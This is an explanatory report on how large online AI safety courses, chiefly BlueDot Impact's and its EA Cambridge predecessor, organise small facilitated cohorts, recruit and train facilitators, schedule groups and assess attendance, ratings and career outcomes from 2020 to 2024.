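# Facilitators and small-group discussion in large online AI safety courses

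## How a facilitated online course works

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Since 2021, a few organisations have taught it online to thousands of people, mostly without lectures. Participants read on their own and then meet by video call in a cohort, a small discussion group that normally stays together for the whole course. A facilitator leads each cohort's discussion but does not lecture. A round is one run of the whole course, and a large round has dozens of cohorts working through the same curriculum at the same time.

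### Who runs the courses

The largest organiser is BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the groups started in 2021, and the organisation started in 2022 with an AI safety course for 400 participants. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and by then it also taught AI governance and biosecurity. Participants pay nothing because donors cover the cost. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million, and $10 million came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to an earlier job notice, PCDN's *Senior AI Governance Specialist*.

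Other organisers include the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the course AI Safety, Ethics and Society, and student or city groups at MIT, in Buenos Aires, in Montréal and elsewhere. AI Safety Collab (2025) gives local groups a curriculum, templates and facilitator training. Lens Academy also runs a course, and *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, written by a participant, describes how its cohorts continue their arguments in private chat channels between meetings.

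Most of the figures on these courses come from the organisers, who often publish them to recruit. AI Safety Collab reports a 63% completion rate and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 in a notice inviting local groups to sign up. BlueDot Impact gives the number of people it has trained as "10,000+" in one place and 12,000 in another. It doesn't define "trained" in either place, so both figures could include people who enrolled and then dropped out. Organisers know how many cohorts they ran and how many facilitators they paid, so those counts deserve more trust than their accounts of how much people learned.

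### One participant's week

Suppose a lawyer is in the third week of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the course where most newcomers start. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) Before the course began, she told the organisers when she was free, and they tried to place her in a cohort that met at one of those times. The third unit is about how AI could do harm. BlueDot Impact lists topics for the unit including loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, followed by an exercise that brings the arguments together.

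For each unit, a participant spends about three hours reading and writing alone, then two hours on Zoom with about eight peers and a facilitator. The course has five units. Participants can take one a week, which fits around a job, or all five on consecutive days. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a course for people who already understand roughly how language models learn, keeps the same cycle over six units. Under BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, a participant who can't make their usual session joins another cohort for that week.

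A facilitator follows a session plan, which is a timed list of activities for the call. One session in BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) covers what AI safety is and lasts an hour and fifty minutes. Participants start by typing open questions about the reading into a shared document. They then vote, on gut feeling, on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", discuss in pairs why they voted differently, and debate their disagreements as a group.

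After a short break, each participant teaches their partner about a case of misalignment they have brought, meaning an AI system that did something other than what its designers intended. One partner explains their case for seven minutes without looking at notes while the other asks questions, and then they swap. Back in the full group, a few people explain from memory the case they just heard and say what kind of misalignment it was. The group spends the last 15 minutes on takeaways and feedback.

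### Why the reading comes first

Educators call this arrangement a flipped classroom: students first study the material at home and then apply it in class, instead of hearing a lecture in class and applying it at home. *Using a virtual flipped classroom model to promote critical thinking*, an account of online graduate teaching in the United States, reports that the format makes students responsible for arriving prepared, while teachers use the live hours for case discussions, role play and problem-solving, and give immediate feedback. The standard version uses recorded lectures, but AI safety courses mostly use articles and papers instead. Few of the organisers use the term "flipped classroom", though the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) does in its *AI Safety Fundamentals*.

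One reason to use live sessions for discussion is that time with a knowledgeable facilitator is the most expensive part of the course, and going over the reading would waste it. Participants can read an article alone at any time, but they can only find out why a colleague disagrees with it when the colleague is there.

Participants also owe it to each other to prepare. In the case-study exercise, someone who hasn't prepared has nothing to teach their partner, who loses seven minutes. A software engineer wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the weekly rhythm kept them on track through a busy few weeks, and that the discussions made the material stick in a way solo reading had not. This is one account from someone who finished and liked the course, and people who fell behind and left would probably describe it differently.

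Research on flipped classrooms in general is mildly encouraging. *Flipped classrooms in higher education during the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The largest that it describes in detail, by van Alten and colleagues, covered 114 comparisons of flipped and ordinary teaching in secondary schools and beyond. It found a small gain in learning and no difference in student satisfaction. Those students had grades or degrees at stake, which gave them a reason to do the reading that volunteers on a free course lack. The findings support putting the reading before the meeting, but because the comparison was with ordinary classes, they do not measure what a facilitated discussion adds for someone who would otherwise have read the same articles alone.

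The design fails when people arrive unprepared. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student group's eight-week course, avoids this problem by assigning no work outside its weekly meetings. Everyone then arrives equally prepared, but they have to learn the material during the meeting as well as discuss it.

### What a facilitator does

Instead of lecturing, a facilitator tries to get participants to explain the subject to one another and to notice where their explanations break down. In its recruitment notice, *Facilitator*, BlueDot Impact asks for people skilled in the Socratic method, which means drawing out someone's reasoning through questions. The notice includes the heading "Discussion Leadership, Not Lecturing" and lists a preference for lecture-style teaching as a reason to reject an applicant.

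Much of the facilitator's work is practical, such as keeping time, opening and closing the breakout rooms, and picking who reports back. In one exercise from the 2024 plans, a cohort learns that a secretive company will release a very powerful AI system in 24 hours, and has to decide what to do. The facilitator presses the group to make vague ideas concrete and has people debate them. Halfway through, the facilitator announces that, in the scenario, North Korea has stolen the system.

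The rest of the facilitator's job is managing people. McCurdy's *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide* collects advice from a survey of experienced facilitators to train about 100 new ones for online courses on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It advises facilitators to ask why someone might disagree when everyone agrees, to have people define any jargon they use, and to leave tangents until the group has covered the week's points. It also suggests having a friendly word afterwards with anyone who talks too much, and asking someone who never talks a direct question when they look as if they have something to add. The guide recommends tolerating silences, because people may just be thinking.

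Running a discussion takes no knowledge of AI, but participants ask questions that the reading does not answer, and a facilitator who knows only the reading cannot help much with those. Organisers therefore look for people who can run a discussion and also know the field. Fewer people meet both requirements than meet either one.

Facilitators spend about as many hours a week on the course as participants do. BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?*, an earlier recruitment page, divided five hours a week into two for reviewing the curriculum, two for the call, and one for other preparation, administration and follow-up. Facilitators of AI Safety, Ethics and Society spend about five hours a week on a cohort, including a weekly attendance report. Both courses add a project phase of about four weeks, in which participants work on their own projects and the facilitator hosts regular check-ins.

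### The arithmetic of scale

A recorded lecture costs the same to make whether fifty people watch it or fifty thousand. Discussion offers no such saving, since a cohort of eighty would no longer be a conversation. Two divisions give the number of facilitators that a round needs:

cohorts = participants ÷ cohort size

facilitators = cohorts ÷ cohorts per facilitator

With 1,000 participants in cohorts of eight, an organiser has 125 cohorts to fill. If each facilitator takes one cohort, that means finding 125 facilitators. If each takes five, 25 will do. Changing the cohort size moves the totals too, though within a narrower range:

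| Cohort size | Cohorts for 1,000 participants | Facilitators with one cohort each | Facilitators with five cohorts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| 8 | 125 | 125 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

In practice, participants don't always divide evenly into cohorts. They live in different time zones and are free on different evenings, so some cohorts start small, and they shrink further as people drop out. BlueDot Impact warns its facilitators that it sometimes disbands or reshuffles groups because of attendance. Growth also increases the number of cohorts needed. With eight people in each, the 400 participants in 2022 would fill 50 cohorts, and the 3,500 people trained in 2024 would fill nearly 440 over the year.

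The supply of facilitators can therefore limit how many people a course admits. The Center for AI Safety says on its recruitment page that it can take more participants as it finds more excellent facilitators. McCurdy likewise named a lack of skilled moderators as one bottleneck for large discussion programmes, and wrote the training to ease it.

An organiser who wants to grow can look for more facilitators or give the existing ones more cohorts. The second option saves some labour. Suppose the two hours spent rereading the curriculum serve all of a facilitator's cohorts, while the other three hours recur for each one. A facilitator with one cohort then works five hours a week, and a facilitator with five works 17. Across the whole round, the total falls from 625 hours a week to 425, entirely because 100 fewer people have to reread the curriculum. The organiser also has 100 fewer people to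 recruit, train and supervise, and a facilitator who leads the same session five times a week has a good chance to improve. But if a facilitator with five cohorts turns out to be poor or quits, forty participants suffer, rather than the eight in a single cohort.

The workload affects whether facilitators can be volunteers. Some people will volunteer five hours a week alongside a job or a degree, but seventeen hours is close to half a working week, and few people can do that much unpaid. BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety both pay facilitators, with a lower rate for each extra cohort because the preparation is already done. A course provider can also let outside groups find the facilitators. BlueDot Impact (2026) sets out terms on which outside groups may run independent versions of its courses. One such version is AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, in which a single group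 of 10 to 12 people meets in person on Monday evenings in November and December 2026. This arrangement adds participants without adding to BlueDot Impact's payroll, but BlueDot Impact loses much of its control over the sessions.

Organisers also have to decide how closely facilitators should follow a plan. An organiser with 125 facilitators cannot sit in on every call, and a detailed session plan gives inexperienced facilitators something to fall back on. But an expert may find the same plan a nuisance, and a cohort may not want to cut off a good argument when the time runs out. BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety both supply a guide for each session and let facilitators adapt it. A founder of BlueDot Impact, replying to a reader of *How educational courses help build fields*, said that open discussion alone was sometimes less valuable, and that he would rather give a group a few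 specific prompts or a question to settle. He added that the only way to know for sure was to try it.

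## 2020–2021: From an open reading group to matched groups of five

In 2020 the only regular event in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was an open discussion group run by a future co-founder of BlueDot Impact. Whoever turned up talked about a technical paper or a blog post. It was never clear whether members needed to know machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, in which programs learn from data. Some had followed the field for years, while others had only just heard of it.

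Many newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back. The experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas and learned little. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, which differed from person to person. Attendance stayed low, and the quality of each meeting depended on who came.

In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge working on AI safety, discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that covered the subject in order. Between January and March 2021 they tested it on ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world. Ngo led one cohort of five for seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, led the other.

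The pilot tested the readings and trained the ten leaders to facilitate later rounds. They could learn how to run a session by attending seven led by a researcher. But ten people were too few to staff a large course, and at least 18 of the 28 people who led cohorts that summer had not been in the pilot.

Ngo's curriculum consisted mostly of existing articles, papers and videos, with notes and discussion prompts for each week. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to build an AI safety course from its own materials and failed. One of its organisers, commenting on Ngo (2021), *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, thought the main difference was that the Cambridge organisers used existing readings and so could concentrate on delivery. Ngo replied that he had lacked the time to write much, and that the format came from courses that effective altruism groups already ran at universities.

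### The fellowships that served as a model

Those courses were called fellowships, though they came with no salary or academic post. Introductory fellowships covered effective altruism in general, while cause-specific ones covered a single problem, as Ngo's curriculum did for AI safety. The undated guide *Cause-specific fellowships* puts group size at about three to eight participants.

The group size came partly from trial and error. *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (Jeyapragasan, 2021) describes the first fellowship at Stanford University as one weekly discussion with 15 to 20 participants. The organisers provided catered food every week, yet only one participant became more involved afterwards, largely through a friendship with one of the organisers. Stanford then switched to small groups, with two to five participants per organiser. Attendance rose, and more people did the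 reading. The organisers could answer each person's doubts and made friends with the participants. In Jeyapragasan's experience, groups of three worked best. After the change, five to ten participants regularly asked how to get more involved, and one to three people per quarter became highly engaged organisers.

Jeyapragasan gives no attendance figures for either format, and other things changed along with group size. Over the same two years, the Stanford group grew from one active organiser to a large team. Jeyapragasan had a grant to work on the group and spent about 40 hours a week on it, much of that in one-to-one conversations. A team like that would probably have attracted more people whatever the discussion size. The comparison is good evidence that discussions of 15 to 20 people were too large for that group, but weak evidence that groups of three work better than groups of five or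 eight.

A reader who had worked on an online animal advocacy course worried that if one person left a group of three or four, the rest might be demoralised by losing so much of the group at once. The reader asked whether any of Stanford's groups had disappeared as members left.

Organisers from Yale, McGill and Northeastern universities had found another way to keep discussions small. Their *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* describes a weekly video call with 15 participants and four organisers. After about five minutes of announcements, the organisers split the participants at random into four breakout rooms of three or four, each with an organiser. Because the groups changed every week, nobody spent the whole course with a quiet group or a weak facilitator, and everyone got to know everyone else.

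Average attendance was 95%, and all 15 participants finished. The organisers attributed this only partly to the format. They also credited the timing, since people had spare time and wanted company in the first summer of the pandemic, and the selection of participants from 80 applicants after interviews. They later found that their selection scores did not predict who would stay involved, and stopped recommending the selection process. The format also required all the participants to be free at the same hour, which became a bigger problem as courses spread across the world.

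It was easier to add more groups when each had fixed members and its own meeting time. In early 2021 the Stanford and Oxford fellowships, which had opened to people anywhere during the pandemic, developed into a shared online programme, EA Virtual Programs. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counted over 600 participants and 100 facilitators in the programme's first quarter. Chua and Abele, in *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month*, put the total for the first half of the year at 959 participants. In surveys for two of the rounds, respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at an average of 9.15 out of 10, but only about 30% of participants usually responded. By the time EA Cambridge opened its own course to the public, organisers knew they could run a hundred small groups online, but they knew much less about how the groups affected participants.

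### Summer 2021

EA Cambridge opened applications for the second round of the course, its first public round, in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50 people to apply, but the organisers reported 258 applications in one place and 268 in another. They accepted 168 people who fitted the intended audience, and the supply of facilitators limited how many they could take.

There were 28 facilitators, and five of them took two cohorts. The number of cohorts follows:

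23 facilitators × 1 cohort + 5 facilitators × 2 cohorts = 33 cohorts

168 participants ÷ 33 cohorts = 5.1 participants per cohort

Other accounts round these numbers differently. Ngo reported around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, while *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, a recruitment notice for the next round, gives 170 and 30.

The course began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for participants with little background in it. For the next seven weeks, each cohort met on Zoom for an hour and a half, after about two hours of reading. Most cohorts studied technical safety research. A few spent the last three weeks on AI governance instead, and three facilitators specialised in it. Participants could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. Half of those who gave their age were 24 or younger, and the youngest was 16.

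### Matching people by knowledge and free time

The organisers wanted to avoid the reading group's mixture of experts and beginners, so they sorted people by knowledge before considering their availability. They ranked participants by their knowledge of AI safety, their knowledge of machine learning and their career stage, and ranked facilitators the same way.

They then split the list of participants into batches of 15 adjacent names and assigned three facilitators of similar rank to each batch. Eleven full batches make 165 people and 33 cohorts, with three people left to place, which is consistent with the totals. Everyone in a batch, including the facilitators, marked their free hours on a shared online calendar made with LettuceMeet.

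The last step was to divide each batch into three cohorts. Thomas Woodside, who had helped organise the Yale fellowship the summer before, wrote an algorithm that collected the free hours from the calendar and looked for three meeting times that each suited one facilitator and five participants, with no participant in two groups. Doing this by hand would have been slow, because there are 756,756 ways to divide 15 people among three facilitators in groups of five, and a division is useful only if all the members of each group share a free slot with their facilitator.

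The batch of 15 was a compromise that gave the algorithm some choice of whom to put together while keeping their backgrounds similar. The organisers thought that one calendar for all 168 people would be a mess. If they had fixed each group of five by rank alone, members in distant time zones might have had no hour in common. A larger batch would have made times easier to find, but the members of each group would have had less similar backgrounds.

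The ranking relied on application forms in which Erwan had asked open questions, such as what applicants would like to learn about AI safety. Some people answered at length and others in one sentence, which made their backgrounds hard to compare. Erwan thought the course had probably turned away some good candidates because they wrote briefly. Short answers must also have put some accepted applicants in the wrong batch.

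The calendar tool caused more trouble, and most of it fell on people far from Britain:

- In India, which was four and a half hours ahead of British time, the calendar showed a single hour of each day instead of 24. Erwan sent those participants a different tool and copied their answers across by hand.
- In California, the column headed "Sunday" started at 4 p.m., which was midnight in Britain, and ran on to 4 p.m. on Monday. The calendar did not mark where Monday began, so people could not tell which day they were filling in.
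- The calendar carried the dates of the first week. Some people entered their free hours for that week alone, when the organisers needed the hours they could keep all summer.

The third mistake would have been hard to spot at first, because a cohort could meet in week one at a time that some of its members could not make in week three. Erwan advised other organisers against using the tool, and EA Cambridge began work on its own scheduling system, which was developed much further in later rounds.

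### Preparing the facilitators

Some of the 28 facilitators had led many discussions and others none. In the organisers' rough classification, 11 had the machine learning knowledge of a computer science undergraduate, 13 had practical machine learning skills but no doctorate, three had a doctorate, and one worked in machine learning professionally. All had read about AI safety before. When the course began, those who answered the survey had already read an average of 68% of the core readings and 38% of the optional ones.

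EA Cambridge offered facilitators a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and then took turns playing the facilitator in a discussion that was going badly. McCurdy had used the same exercise at the start of the year to train the facilitators of EA Virtual Programs. By McCurdy's account, half of the main session was role-play in small breakout rooms, where one person led a discussion and the others played types of people who make discussions difficult. The first trainees had five minutes to act and three to discuss how it had gone. Some found three minutes too short, so McCurdy changed the split to four minutes each, and the complaints stopped.

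Of the 82 trainees who told McCurdy what had been most valuable, 80 named the role-play and two named the presentation. Four asked for a written version of advice that McCurdy had already sent them, which suggests that they had not opened it. McCurdy did not measure whether the trainees then ran better discussions. In Cambridge, the workshop was optional and lasted an hour.

The facilitators had a written guide with general tips and prompts for each week's discussion. They were free to depart from it, and some later described what had worked. One method was to give participants about ten minutes at the start to read the prompts and add their own questions, then have them vote on which to discuss. Another was to let each participant pick a week, summarise its readings and chair the discussion.

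The guide left a gap around the exercises in each week's curriculum, which were mostly longer questions to think about during or after the reading. Many participants skipped them because, they said, their facilitator never brought them up. People did the readings because the discussion depended on them, which wasn't true of the exercises.

### Ratings and attendance

EA Cambridge asked participants after the course to rate its parts out of ten. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around the average.

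| What participants rated | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the course | 8.51 | 1.30 |
| Their facilitator | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 | 1.32 |
| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
| Project | 6.55 | 2.52 |
| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

Participants rated their facilitators higher than the discussions they led. People may be kinder about a person they have met every week than about an activity. A good facilitator can also have a poor discussion when few people turn up or nobody disagrees. Discussion scores varied more than reading scores, which makes sense because everyone on a track had much the same readings while each cohort had its own conversation.

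Only 83 of the 168 participants answered. With that many answers, chance would shift the average rating for facilitators by only a few tenths of a point. Nonresponse is a larger problem, because people who left early or disliked the course were probably less likely to fill in the form. If the 85 who didn't answer would have given their facilitators a 6, the average for all 168 would be 7.2 rather than the published 8.41. Their actual views are unknown, so the published figure is best read as the view of people who mostly stayed to the end. The ranking of the parts of the course is more reliable than the scores themselves, because largely the same people rated each part.

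Cohorts also sent in only about two and a half answers each. A cohort that stopped meeting in its third week may have sent in none, and its facilitator's rating would then be missing from the average.

The attendance figure covers everyone accepted, so it does not have this weakness. About 120 people, or 71%, came to at least three-quarters of the discussions, which means they missed at most one of the seven. The other 48 or so missed at least two, and some stopped coming altogether. Regular attenders well outnumbered survey respondents, so nearly all the ratings could have come from regular attenders.

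About 83% of respondents felt able to contribute to the weekly discussions, 11% felt partly able, and 2% felt unable. Some of those who were less comfortable said they knew less than others in their cohort or were more junior, even though matching by knowledge was meant to prevent this. Others had no strong opinion on the week's topic or struggled with the language.

Of the 28 facilitators, 15 answered a facilitator survey. They reported spending an average of 2.6 hours a week on the course outside the sessions, with a standard deviation of 1.7 hours. Including the session, the total was about four hours for someone with one cohort. The true average could be higher if the busiest facilitators had no time for the survey, or lower if the least committed ignored it. The recruitment notice for the next round, which offered an £800 stipend, listed a commitment of about four hours a week, while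 Ngo's post advertising the same round listed two to three.

Facilitators also guessed how many people in their cohort were at least 80% likely to make a career in AI safety. The average guess was 1.5, nearly a third of a cohort of five. These guesses were impressions formed over seven weeks by people who had volunteered to bring others into the field. The participants had also arrived interested, and those who answered recalled putting their own chances at 57.5% before the course.

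### Cohorts that shrank to nothing

Some cohorts thrived, but a few lost members until nobody was left. Small groups are vulnerable to this even when most people are reliable. If each participant has a 75% chance of attending any session, independently of the others, a cohort of five will have two people or fewer at about one session in ten, and a cohort of eight at about one in 240. Once two of the five have left for good, there is a 16% chance each week that at most one participant will attend. In practice the risk is probably higher, because a person who has sat through a nearly empty session has less reason to come to the next.

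Groups at EA Virtual Programs also shrank. One participant who joined its introductory course in December 2021 started with six others, and two or three of them were left by the fourth week. This happened even though the cohort had started with a couple more people than those in Cambridge.

Erwan blamed the failures in Cambridge partly on poor matches and uneven facilitation. Rescheduling sessions also caused friction, especially in cohorts spread across distant time zones. A participant who could not make one week could miss it, ask the whole cohort to reschedule, or write to Erwan, who would look for another cohort with room. Finding these places made up much of the administrative work during the course, and Erwan was running the round without a proper team.

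For the next round, the organisers planned to vet facilitators more closely, improve training, and use clearer application forms to match people more accurately. They wanted to make it easy to switch cohorts for a week, and to send anyone who missed a session an automatic email listing suitable cohorts that had yet to meet. They also considered lining up reserve facilitators who could step in when someone's schedule changed.

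They also intended to respond sooner to poor attendance. In the summer they had sent participants a form for dropping out after the first week, but had done little when someone missed several sessions in a row. In future they would more often disband a cohort when its attendance fell very low, and offer the remaining members places elsewhere. The facilitator of a disbanded cohort might join a more advanced one as a participant.

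Erwan also considered moving everyone to a new cohort halfway through the course, which would have let people meet roughly twice as many others. This was closer to the Yale design, but Erwan leaned heavily against it. The members of each new group would have had to get to know one another from scratch, and the organisers would have had to find 33 meeting times again.

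## 2022–2023: A shortage of facilitators and the first structured training

The next round, from January to March 2022, was about twice as large. The organisers received 450 applications for the alignment course, which covered technical safety research, and made 342 offers, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. In the summer they had taken 168 people. Cohorts also grew from five participants to about six, which reduced the number of facilitators needed for 342 people from about 68 to 57, still twice the 28 who had led cohorts in the summer.

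The organisers struggled to find 57 facilitators. They sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking whether they would lead a cohort or could suggest someone else. BlueDot Impact later described the shortage as a significant barrier to growth. Past participants were an obvious source because they already knew the curriculum, but filling every place this way would have required one in three of the summer course's participants. A course can staff itself at a constant size if one participant in six returns to lead a cohort, but it needs one in three if it doubles every round.

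### The £800 stipend

EA Cambridge had expected to run short of facilitators with the right expertise and offered each facilitator £800. They could keep the money or donate it to EA Cambridge or EA Funds, which makes grants to effective altruism projects. The organisers said they wanted everyone with the relevant knowledge to be able to take part, whatever their finances.

The advertised workload was about four hours a week for eight weeks, so the stipend came to £25 an hour. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with Erwan, posted the advertisement, *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* (2021), under the name Jamie B. Applicants had to know at least half of the readings in one of the two curricula, alignment or governance, and be able to summarise the ideas. They didn't need experience of leading discussions, because the organisers offered training and a weekly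 guide with prompts. The advertisement appeared on 6 December, and the deadline to sign up was the 15th.

BlueDot Impact puts the cost of the round at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. An £800 stipend for a facilitator with six students works out to £133 per student, so facilitators' pay could have made up about 30% of the total. BlueDot Impact doesn't break the figure down, and some facilitators may have given their stipends back.

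Money does not seem to have been the main attraction for at least one facilitator. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds (2023) describes taking the course in 2021 and then leading a paid cohort in both 2022 and 2023. His reasons included understanding the subject better, keeping up with research, practising explaining the material and meeting possible future colleagues, but he does not list the pay. However, the organisers' difficulty was with people who declined to facilitate, and Reynolds agreed both times.

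### Administration by hand

Two staff members spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one then worked full-time on logistics for three months. Together, these tasks took about 17 person-weeks, before any work on improving the curriculum or organising events.

In the advertisement *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, Jamie B (2022) estimated that sorting people into cohorts took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks. One computer program clustered people with similar backgrounds, and a second divided batches of about 50 participants and facilitators into cohorts. These batches were nearly three times the size of the summer's, so the second program had far more combinations of people and meeting times to choose from. But staff had to transfer the results from one program to the next manually.

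Cohort switches took another five to ten hours a week for a round of 500 people. (The advertisement gives 520 participants rather than 342, probably because it includes the governance course.) BlueDot Impact later estimated that each switch took staff five to ten minutes. Together, the two estimates imply between 30 and 120 switches a week.

The organisers did not know who was coming to the sessions. They asked facilitators to report attendance on a form after each session, but facilitators usually ignored it. The curriculum was a static web page, so the organisers had no record of who had done the reading either. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact was still not tracking attendance and described participants' self-reports as patchy.

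This made it hard for the organisers to step in sooner when a cohort began to shrink, as they had planned, because a facilitator whose cohort was losing members could leave the form blank. The missing forms also cast some doubt on the attendance figure for summer 2021. After that round, the organisers had planned automatic reminders for facilitators who did not fill in their forms, which suggests that forms had gone missing then too.

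### Training for people who already knew the subject

The team behind the course left EA Cambridge in 2022 to found BlueDot Impact. In the founding announcement, they said they had spent months working with teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging. For the February to April 2023 round, BlueDot Impact invited people with experience working on AI alignment to apply as facilitators, whereas the year before, applicants had only needed to know half the readings.

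People with that background needed more help with running a group than with the subject. BlueDot Impact asked two academics, Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, to design the training. Their paper, *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, describes two 90-minute online sessions a week apart, with one to two hours of reading or written exercises as preparation.

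In March 2023 Saeri and Noetel adapted the training for people who run effective altruism groups and events in Australia and New Zealand. They lengthened each session to two hours but kept much of the structure and content. Their detailed description covers this second version, so some exercises may differ from those BlueDot Impact's facilitators did.

The first week dealt with what a facilitator is for, as distinct from a teacher, and the second with techniques for managing a discussion. One technique was a cycle of six steps called APPLES, taken from a book by Jones, *Mastering Facilitation*. In a cohort on AI safety, it might run as follows:

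1. Ask: the facilitator asks why a company might release an AI system that its own staff think is unsafe.
2. Pause: everyone has a moment to think.
3. Pick: the facilitator invites someone who has not spoken yet.
4. Listen: that person answers without interruption.
5. Elaborate: the facilitator develops the answer, perhaps by connecting it to something in the reading.
6. Summarise: after a few more people have spoken, the facilitator draws their answers together and asks the next question.

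Saeri and Noetel let facilitators depart from the cycle. They wanted facilitators to keep asking themselves what the group's purpose was at that moment, and to use the answer to choose which question to ask, whether to pick anyone and what to put in the summary. For example, a summary that smooths over disagreement is unhelpful if the purpose is to find out where people disagree.

Trainees spent much of the live time practising on one another. In one exercise, a trainee led a discussion of about 15 minutes on common ways facilitation goes wrong, while the others took part and added notes to a shared online whiteboard. Everyone then spent a few minutes writing feedback, with the leader assessing their own performance. In a longer, 40-minute exercise, one trainee led the group in criticising an existing learning activity, another then led its redesign, and both received comments at the end.

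These exercises gave each trainee more time leading a discussion than the role-play in the one-hour workshop of 2021 had. The discussions were about facilitation itself, so trainees learned the theory while they practised. They also had a week between sessions to think about the first round of feedback before trying again.

### What the trainers measured

Fourteen people expressed interest in the adapted course, and Saeri and Noetel invited 11. Nine completed a survey beforehand and seven afterwards. Average confidence across five areas of facilitation rose by about half a point on a five-point scale. Confidence rose most in managing participants and least in asking questions. The trainers had added activities on group dynamics after the first survey because trainees had asked for help with that topic, which may explain part of the difference.

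Half a point is a small gain, and missing answers could account for some of it, because Saeri and Noetel compared the average of nine answers in the first survey with the average of seven in the second. Suppose seven trainees rated themselves 3.5 in the first survey and two rated themselves 1.25, for an average of 3.0. If the two less confident trainees skipped the second survey and nobody else changed their answer, the average would rise to 3.5. The actual ratings were probably less extreme, since most of the trainees had some experience, but the sample is too small to rule out such an effect.

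Trainees' median rating for the course's helpfulness was the highest available, and five of the seven gave a 9 or 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. Saeri and Noetel report this as a net promoter score of 71, a measure based on the percentage of people who give a 9 or 10. If one of the five had given an 8, the score would have been 57.

Three months later, trainees said they were listening more actively, summarising more and checking more often that they had understood people. They also said that more people were joining in at their events, but they reported little or no effect on the wider effective altruism community. All of this evidence comes from the trainees, because nobody observed the events or asked the people attending them.

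Saeri and Noetel doubted that the model would scale. Some trainees had told them that the most valuable part was an atmosphere in which they could fail, hear criticism and try again. The trainers thought this depended on carefully choosing the setting, participants and leaders. That is possible with 11 people, but a course with 60 facilitators would need several such groups, each with a skilled trainer. BlueDot Impact later reduced the number of people it had to train by hiring Teaching Fellows, who each led five to ten cohorts.

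No comparable figures exist for the AI safety facilitators who took the original training. They knew more about their subject at the start and led the same kind of discussion every week, while the community organisers ran everything from reading groups to conferences. The training may have suited the facilitators better, but this evaluation doesn't test that.

### From 18 people to 123

In early 2024 BlueDot Impact followed up on the 342 people it had accepted two years before. From their application forms and CVs, it judged that 18 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted. Using LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and an alumni survey, it counted 123 who were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105. BlueDot Impact gives the 123 as 37% of the intake, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

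It divided the 105 according to what they had written when they applied:

| Group | People | BlueDot Impact's view of the course's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Had shown no interest in an AI safety career | 20 | Most would not be in the field without the course |
| Had wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans | 85 | The course helped them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them |

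In its conclusion, BlueDot Impact drops the word "most" and counts all 20 as people who would otherwise be elsewhere. The £150,000 comes to about £1,400 per person if divided among all 105 who entered the field, but about £7,500 if divided among only those 20.

The post's title originally described the alumni as "having an impact". BlueDot Impact changed the wording after a reader objected that doing AI safety work is not the same as having an impact. The narrower claim still has a problem, because its starting number, 342, is the number of people offered a place. Some of them may have declined or stopped after a week, and without attendance records BlueDot Impact could not separate them from the people who came to every session.

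A larger problem is that nobody knows how many of the 105 would have entered the field anyway. They had applied for a course on AI safety, and the organisers had selected them partly for their potential to work on it. BlueDot Impact does not say how many other participants had similar plans and never carried them out, so readers cannot tell whether the 85 did unusually well. Bernardi himself wrote in 2024 that the organisers of such courses can never know which steps people took because of the course, since people sign up when they are already interested.

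Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, is more hopeful about finding out. She checked 17 programmes that train people for AI safety careers, including BlueDot Impact's, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. She suggests comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, since the two groups should be much alike. Their later jobs are mostly visible online, so the method does not depend on surveys. In the 2022 round, 108 applicants received no offer, and only some of them will have been close to the cutoff, which is probably too few for a clear answer from one round. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes. She adds that a job counts as growth for the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled it.

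*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, so some of the people who wanted to enter it in January 2022 would have found jobs by 2024 without taking a course. The figure of 123 also looks surprisingly high against McAleese's totals, since it would be at least a ninth of the field's workers. Either the course had become one of the main routes into the field, or BlueDot Impact counted jobs as AI safety work that McAleese would have left out.

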